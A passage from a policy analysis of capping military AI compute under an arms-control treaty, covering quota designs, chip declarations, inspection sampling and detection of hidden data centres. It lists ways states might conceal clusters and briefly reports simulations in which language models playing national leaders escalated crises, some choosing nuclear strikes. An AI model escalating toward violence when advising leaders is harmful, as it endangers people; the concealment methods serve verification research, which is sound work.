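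The strictest of these limits would leave no room for a military quota. If governments could tolerate 100,000 H100-equivalents, there might be room for one in most countries, which have no military programme on that scale, but probably not in the United States. The loosest limit would also become harder to defend each year as algorithms improved.

The amount of computing power a military has is a weaker guide to the danger it poses than the amount of nerve agent it has. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In one study, all five models escalated, and in rare cases some chose nuclear strikes. A general who takes advice from such a model needs only the few machines that run it. A quota would therefore do almost nothing about this risk,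 which calls for rules on how armed forces use AI.

Capacity does matter for other things. A state with 100 times as many chips can search 100 times as many intercepted calls, run 100 times as many copies of a cyberattack program, or train a much larger model. A quota could limit these activities, but unlike the chemical ceiling, it would restrict the uses the armed forces want the chips for.

Shrinking the exemption is one way to recover something like the chemical gap. If inspectors could check that a military data centre was following the rules without learning its secrets, only the most sensitive work would need to stay outside inspection, and a small quota might cover it. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance while keeping models, data and code confidential, but say that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.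 Until they are, a small quota would force governments to choose between opening military sites to inspectors and giving up computing they want.

### Equal quotas

If the parties can't derive a quota from need, they have to bargain over shares. The Convention sets the same one-tonne limit for every state. An equal limit on military AI compute would be generous to states with few chips and severe for the United States.

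If an agreement had 193 members, as the Convention does, and each held 10,000 H100-equivalents, together they would hold 1.93 million, almost a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. At one tonne each, the Convention's members could hold only 193 tonnes of agent in total, a tiny amount compared with the old stockpiles.

Allies could pool their quotas too. The 32 members of NATO would be entitled to 320,000 H100-equivalents, and an analyst in Washington could use a cluster in Norway over a network. States can't pool sarin this way, because a shipment counts towards the receiving state's annual limit. China and Russia have fewer formal allies, so they would have good reason to demand a rule that counted remote use against the user's quota. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the related technical problem that progress in distributed training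 may let small clusters combine for large training runs.

The same issue arises within a country, because a government can rent chips as well as buy them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A defence ministry could sign a similar contract, and the American request includes money for facilities that contractors own and operate. The quota would therefore have to cover all the capacity a state withholds from inspection, whoever owns it.

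### Proportional quotas

Proportional quotas would fit demand better, but the parties would have to agree on what they should be proportional to. If each state could exempt 1% of its national AI capacity, China's quota would be about 11,000 chips, since Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to it. A few large American companies own more than half of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI, so the United States would get more than 100,000. China would be unlikely to sign an agreement that locked in a US quota nine times the size of its own.

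Many American-owned chips are in other countries, so the parties would also have to decide whether a data centre abroad counts towards its owner's country or its host. A quota set as a percentage of national capacity would grow with the industry. If capacity tripled in a year, so would the quota, and if algorithms also became three times as efficient, the quota would allow nine times as much effective compute.

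| Basis for the quota | Who would gain | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every state | States with few chips; large alliances | The United States; states with few allies |
| Share of national AI capacity | The United States | China; states that are still building an industry |
| Share of defence spending | The United States | Almost everyone else |
| Equal for the United States and China, lower for others | China | India, Russia, Britain and France; possibly the United States |

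Unequal quotas have caused trouble before. The Washington Naval Treaty gave Britain, the United States and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers found their share humiliating, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

An equal quota for the two leading powers has the better precedent, because START limited each side to 6,000 warheads. But the American and Soviet arsenals were similar in size, so the limit reduced both. The United States and China are far apart in AI chips. A quota of 740,000 H100-equivalents, the middle estimate for the American request, would equal about two-thirds of the total that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China, so it would not limit the Chinese armed forces in practice. A quota low enough to limit them would require the United States to give up most of the compute in its request to Congress.

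## How a compute quota could be declared and checked

Each party would want to know that the others were keeping to the quota. Inspectors would not check what the chips under the quota were used for, but each state would still have to report how many it had and let inspectors count them. Negotiators could start from the Convention's rules for Schedule 1 sites. Some of those rules would work better for chips than they do for nerve agent, while others would fail because of the way armed forces use computers.

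### A short list of sites

Copying the Convention most closely would require a state to keep all its exempt chips in one declared building. Military computing is too spread out for that, so a short list of sites is more realistic. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty takes this approach for both civilian and military clusters. It requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, and it forbids a state from using so many locations that inspectors cannot monitor them all. The treaty's technical body can order a state to concentrate its chips further. One possible standard is that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

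Warships cannot meet that standard. A navy could keep each ship's cluster below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but 300 ships with 15 each would carry 4,500 in total. That is almost half of a national quota of 10,000, and the navy would not have declared any of it. The Convention lets small laboratories go undeclared, but a compute agreement could require the national declaration to include one line for ships and field units, and inspectors could check a few ships in port.

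If a ministry rents a whole hall of chips from a commercial cloud provider, it can declare the hall as a site, and the rest of the building can stay under ordinary inspection. If it rents chips by the hour from a shared pool, there is no fixed set of chips to count, so the agreement would have to ban that kind of rental for exempt work.

A rule meant to stop allies from pooling their quotas could count remote use against the user's quota, but it would be hard to check. Counting chips would show inspectors which country the chips are in, but not whose analysts use them. To find that out, inspectors would need user accounts and network logs, which are among the things the exemption protects. They could enforce only a rule that counts each chip against the country where it is located, which would still allow pooling.

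A list of declared sites could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues think states can manage this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and a state can shield its sites or deter attacks on them. Scher and colleagues point to START, under which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. Both precedents involved two governments that already watched each other closely. A smaller country that gave its list to an international inspectorate would be less able to deter an attack and would have more reason to fear a leak.

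### A description of the building

Before a Schedule 1 site opens, the state describes its location, equipment and layout. The equivalent for a data centre would cover the building, power supply, cooling and network. These physically limit how much computing the site can do, much as vessel sizes limit how much agent a laboratory can make in a batch.

A site's power supply is the most direct limit on how many chips it can run. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so a site that can supply 6.5 megawatts to its computers can run at most 5,000. The cooling plant has to remove the same amount of heat, so an inspector who finds far more cooling than the declared chips need has reason to ask why. The power limit has to cover generators as well as the grid connection, and it allows more computing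 whenever the site installs more efficient chips.

Training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster links between chips than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict those links, so that a cluster could run models but hardly train new ones. This is the nearest thing in computing to the Convention's ban on continuous production lines, because it limits the equipment whatever the records show. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any data. But a ministry that wanted to train its own models would refuse the restriction, and better methods of training over slow links would weaken it.

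The Convention requires 180 days' notice of any change, which would not suit data centres because they replace equipment constantly. States should give such long notice only for changes to power, cooling and network, and report chip movements in their regular accounts.

### Accounts of chips

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. A state would announce any move, at home or abroad, at least 14 days ahead and would need the technical body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move.

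Quarterly reports would be more frequent than the Convention's yearly accounts, but the burden seems bearable. US rules already require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from certain data centres with special authorisation to receive restricted chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

The arithmetic is simpler than for chemicals:

closing stock = opening stock + received − moved out − destroyed

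A chip account has no term for consumption, which is the hardest figure to check in a chemical balance because inspectors have only the laboratory's notes. The state has to produce a transfer notice or a certificate of destruction for every chip that leaves the account. This is the largest advantage chips have over chemicals for inspectors.

Checking a compute quota depends on strict rules for old chips. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body certified their destruction, and would forbid owners to salvage parts without permission. Defence ministries usually prefer to destroy classified hardware themselves. They could remove the storage drives, then crush the processors in front of inspectors.

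War losses are harder to deal with. If a ship sinks with 200 chips on board, nobody can certify that they were destroyed. A state that could write off chips on its own word could easily hide them, so an agreement might continue to count lost chips against its quota for several years, until they were nearly obsolete.

When chips move from an inspected civilian data centre to an exempt site, their serial numbers should move from one register to the other on the same day, so that each is always listed on exactly one.

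### A sample declaration

The following declaration is for an invented state with a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The state has H100s and an invented newer chip that counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and draws 2 kilowatts.

**Quarterly declaration of excluded military compute, 1 January to 31 March 2028**

| Part 1: Chips | H100 | Newer chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 4,200 | 1,600 | 8,200 |
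| Received from the manufacturer | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Received from inspected civilian sites | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Moved to inspected civilian sites | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Destroyed, with certificates | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stock on 31 March | 3,700 | 2,000 | 8,700 |
| Highest stock at any time | 4,400 | 2,000 | 9,400 |
| Forecast to 30 June: to be received | 0 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Forecast to 30 June: to be destroyed | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

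| Part 2: Sites on 31 March | Power for computers | Cooling | Links between servers | H100 | Newer chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army data centre | 6.5 MW | Water-cooled chillers | Fast | 2,000 | 1,500 | 5,750 |
| Intelligence centre | 3.0 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Fast | 1,100 | 500 | 2,350 |
| Locked hall in a commercial data centre | 0.6 MW | Shared with the building | Slow | 400 | 0 | 400 |
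| 20 ships and field units, at most 15 H100-equivalents each | Own generators | Various | Slow | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | | | | 3,700 | 2,000 | 8,700 |

*Part 3: Lists of serial numbers, rack positions and certificates of destruction are at each site for inspectors to examine.*

The two parts of this page agree on the closing stock. The highest stock, 9,400, is what the state would have had if all the new chips had arrived before any old ones left, and it is under the quota. In the next quarter, the stock would reach 10,700 if all 2,000 new H100-equivalents arrived before any old chips left, so the state has to destroy at least 700 H100s before the last delivery to stay within the quota.

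The chips at the army data centre should draw about 5.6 megawatts, leaving 0.9 megawatts to spare, which is enough for nearly 700 more H100s. There may be an innocent reason, such as room for the forecast deliveries, but on their next visit inspectors would want to see what the spare supply powers.

A rival could also learn a great deal from the page. It would give the state's exempt computing capacity, how fast it is growing and where it is, whereas a declaration that Porton Down holds a few kilograms of sarin reveals almost nothing about the strength of the British army. The chip types and link speeds would even suggest whether a site can train models. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive than declarations of use, which would include models, data and code. That is true for an AI company, but a general staff may want to keep the count itself secret.

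As a compromise, a state could send the inspectorate its national total and a digital fingerprint of each page of the detailed list. Inspectors could learn nothing useful about a page from its fingerprint, but an altered page would no longer match it. They could then choose a site, ask for its page and confirm that the state had not rewritten it for the inspection. Other governments would learn only the total.

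### An agreement for each site

A compute quota would use facility agreements in almost the same form as the Convention's. At a data centre, inspectors would have access to records including delivery notes, rack inventories and electricity bills, but not logs of the jobs the chips ran.

Two minor clauses of the OPCW's model agreement would be useful at sites that change often. One lets authorised representatives of the state and the OPCW modify most of the technical attachments without sending the agreement back to the Executive Council, though either side can revoke its consent within four weeks. The other lets OPCW staff make short visits to attend to monitoring instruments, with access to little else.

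The scope of inspections is more contentious, because published designs for AI verification focus mainly on how chips are used. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor chip use in every declared cluster. At sites that are sensitive for national security, they would rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that special treatment could damage the agreement if other states thought it unfair. But they would still require verification that these sites do no dangerous AI work, and operators would have to switch off any cluster about which the technical body could not get enough assurance. Under a quota, inspectors would count a limited number of chips without checking how they are used.

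The framework of Baker and colleagues makes the cost of this clearer. It breaks verification into four tasks:

- checking that declared work took place as described;
- checking that the declared work follows the rules;
- checking that declared data centres do no undeclared work;
- checking that there are no undeclared data centres.

For exempt chips, the only remaining checks would be the count and the search for undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspectors are least likely to catch it, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part. A state could break any rule on training inside its exempt sites without inspectors noticing, so the quota is the amount of unmonitored compute that the parties agree to tolerate.

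Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify how chips are used. Three are security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A defence ministry would probably reject the taps first, because they intercept the data itself. Power sensors reveal much less, and they could help check a yearly limit on computation by showing how hard the chips were working. But Baker and colleagues list working out the computation behind a power reading as an unsolved problem. Chips that kept a signed total of their own operations would be simpler, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop.

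### Counting chips without seeing the work

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out how American officials or accredited auditors could check chips that companies have exported. The steps would suit a quota with few changes:

1. The site submits its inventory records before the visit.
2. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and look for their serial numbers in the racks.
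3. They compare the result with the site's own inventory of each rack.
4. They take photographs marked with the time and location, and keep screenshots of the matching records.

A military host would object to the photographs, but the rule at Schedule 1 sites, where the host takes any pictures that inspectors request, would address most of the objection.

Sampling works better for chips than for containers of agent, because there are so many chips. Suppose 350 of the 3,500 chips at the army data centre have been secretly removed. If inspectors look for 30 chips chosen at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 35 have been removed, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to look for about 300 chips to raise it to 96%. Missing such a small diversion matters less, because 35 chips add little to anyone's military power.

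The sample would not detect chips the state never listed. Inspectors would have to find those by walking through the building and following the power cables, so the site agreement should include the electrical and cooling rooms in the declared facility.

Inspectors could not rely on the host's software to report a chip's serial number, because the host could alter the software. To see the number on the chip, somebody has to switch off the server and open it. Site staff could do this with the network disconnected and the neighbouring equipment covered, so that inspectors would learn very little beyond the chip's type and number. Inspectors could also use an information barrier, a device that examines something secret and displays only an agreed result, such as whether the chip matches its declaration.

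Inspectors could check a state's declared chips against sales records, a check the OPCW does not have for agent a state makes itself. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and Scher and colleagues argue that even classified programmes probably bought theirs through channels that leave a trace. If a manufacturer's records showed 6,000 chips sold to a ministry that had declared only 4,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 2,000. Export records are weaker evidence because they show all the chips a buyer has ever received, not how many it has now.

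The counting would take few inspectors. If each visit took as many inspector-days as the average Schedule 1 inspection in 2024, visiting 100 exempt sites once a year would take 2,080 inspector-days, or about nine people's work. Full monitoring of civilian data centres would take far more labour, since Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as something states could deploy today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for auditing AI whose strictest level, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

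### Finding undeclared data centres

An accurate count at declared sites shows only that the declared chips are there. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well an agreement could be enforced as the amount of computing needed to violate it falls. They concluded that inspectors could keep control of known chips and track new ones, but that the search for hidden data centres would fail first.

The table combines their account of what a data centre looks like from outside with two figures from Scher and colleagues. The first is how long it would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, their draft's training limit, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at about half the chips' maximum speed. The second is when authorities should have registered clusters of each size.

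| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Size, heat and large power lines | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days | Day 100 |

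Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can, in practice, detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling equipment is the main clue. Only 3% of smaller American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a building of 2,000 square metres stands out. Scher and colleagues similarly think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

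The figure of 10,000 is based on little evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from one open-source classifier of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do much better with sharper images and other sources.

They may also do worse, because the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten say, inspectors could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. There are several ways to try:

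- **Disguise.** A constant heavy load on the electricity grid might be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter.
- **Private power.** Some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A reactor of that size could supply 100,000 H100s without touching the grid.
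- **Going underground.** Methods that detect underground construction may not show whether it is a data centre.
- **Going underwater.** *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would give such sites away. Its starting point is that nobody had seriously investigated this, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale of frontier training.

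Armed forces are best placed to use these methods, since they have closed bases, their own generators and the power to keep aircraft away. The agreement would therefore be weakest at detecting the owners the quota is meant to limit.

If a state has a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents and could hide another 10,000, its rivals have to plan for 20,000. Cutting the quota to 1,000 would only reduce that to 11,000, so negotiators would gain little by pushing the quota far below the size that intelligence services can detect. Wider agreements face the same difficulty. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would regulate clusters from about 16, 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents upwards, all far below 10,000. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), an agreement would very probably cover large clusters, but cheats might train models in small secret data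 centres with methods that they had developed in secret.

### Following the chips instead of the buildings

The number of missing chips limits how much compute a state can hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower estimate is ten times a quota of 10,000.

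Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large facilities. An owner could also report chips at one site and run them at another, so inspectors have to look for serial numbers in the racks.

Undeclared chips should become less of a problem after an agreement takes effect. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Because so few companies are involved, inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry and a documented chain of custody to do this. If it worked, a hidden cluster could not replace its chips, most of which are useful for only a few years. Rivals would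 therefore have most to fear in the years just after signing, and a state that expected to join would have a motive to hide chips beforehand. China's growing domestic chip industry is a weak point in this plan, because a government could divert chips from factories under its control unless inspectors also had access to those factories.

The other way to check a quota is through the technicians, electricians and suppliers a data centre needs, any of whom might report a violation. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to introduce, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. This method would work least well at a small site run by soldiers with security clearances.

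A tip could lead to a challenge inspection, which Scher and colleagues model on those in the Convention. The inspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it. Their draft instead requires approval by consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Negotiators who wanted a believable quota would have to use the Convention's voting rule.

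### Hidden chips compared with hidden agent

A large secret data centre would be easier to find than a militarily useful stock of nerve agent. A tonne of sarin fills about five 200-litre drums, needs no electricity, and cannot be seen by satellite inside a shed. Inspectors found Syria's hidden munitions only after the government fell. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws as much power as a small town while it runs and gives off the same amount of heat.

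AI chips are also harder to move in a hurry than a chemical agent, since someone could carry enough agent for an assassination out in a pocket. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips weigh more than 160 tonnes with their servers. A crew that tried to empty the building within 24 hours would have to drive past inspectors searching the lorries.

The comparison is much closer for small quantities, because finding 100 chips in a shipping container is about as hopeless as finding a few grams of VX. But those few grams can kill, whereas 100 chips would need months to train even a model at the draft's limit. A treaty can still work if inspectors miss small clusters, as long as they can do so little, though better algorithms let them do more every year.

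Chemicals are easier to trace afterwards than computation, because they leave residues in walls, soil and the bodies of victims. Inspectors who reached an empty data centre would find power lines and cooling pipes, but these would not show what the chips had computed. The state might already be using the finished model elsewhere, without giving other governments any evidence of where it came from.
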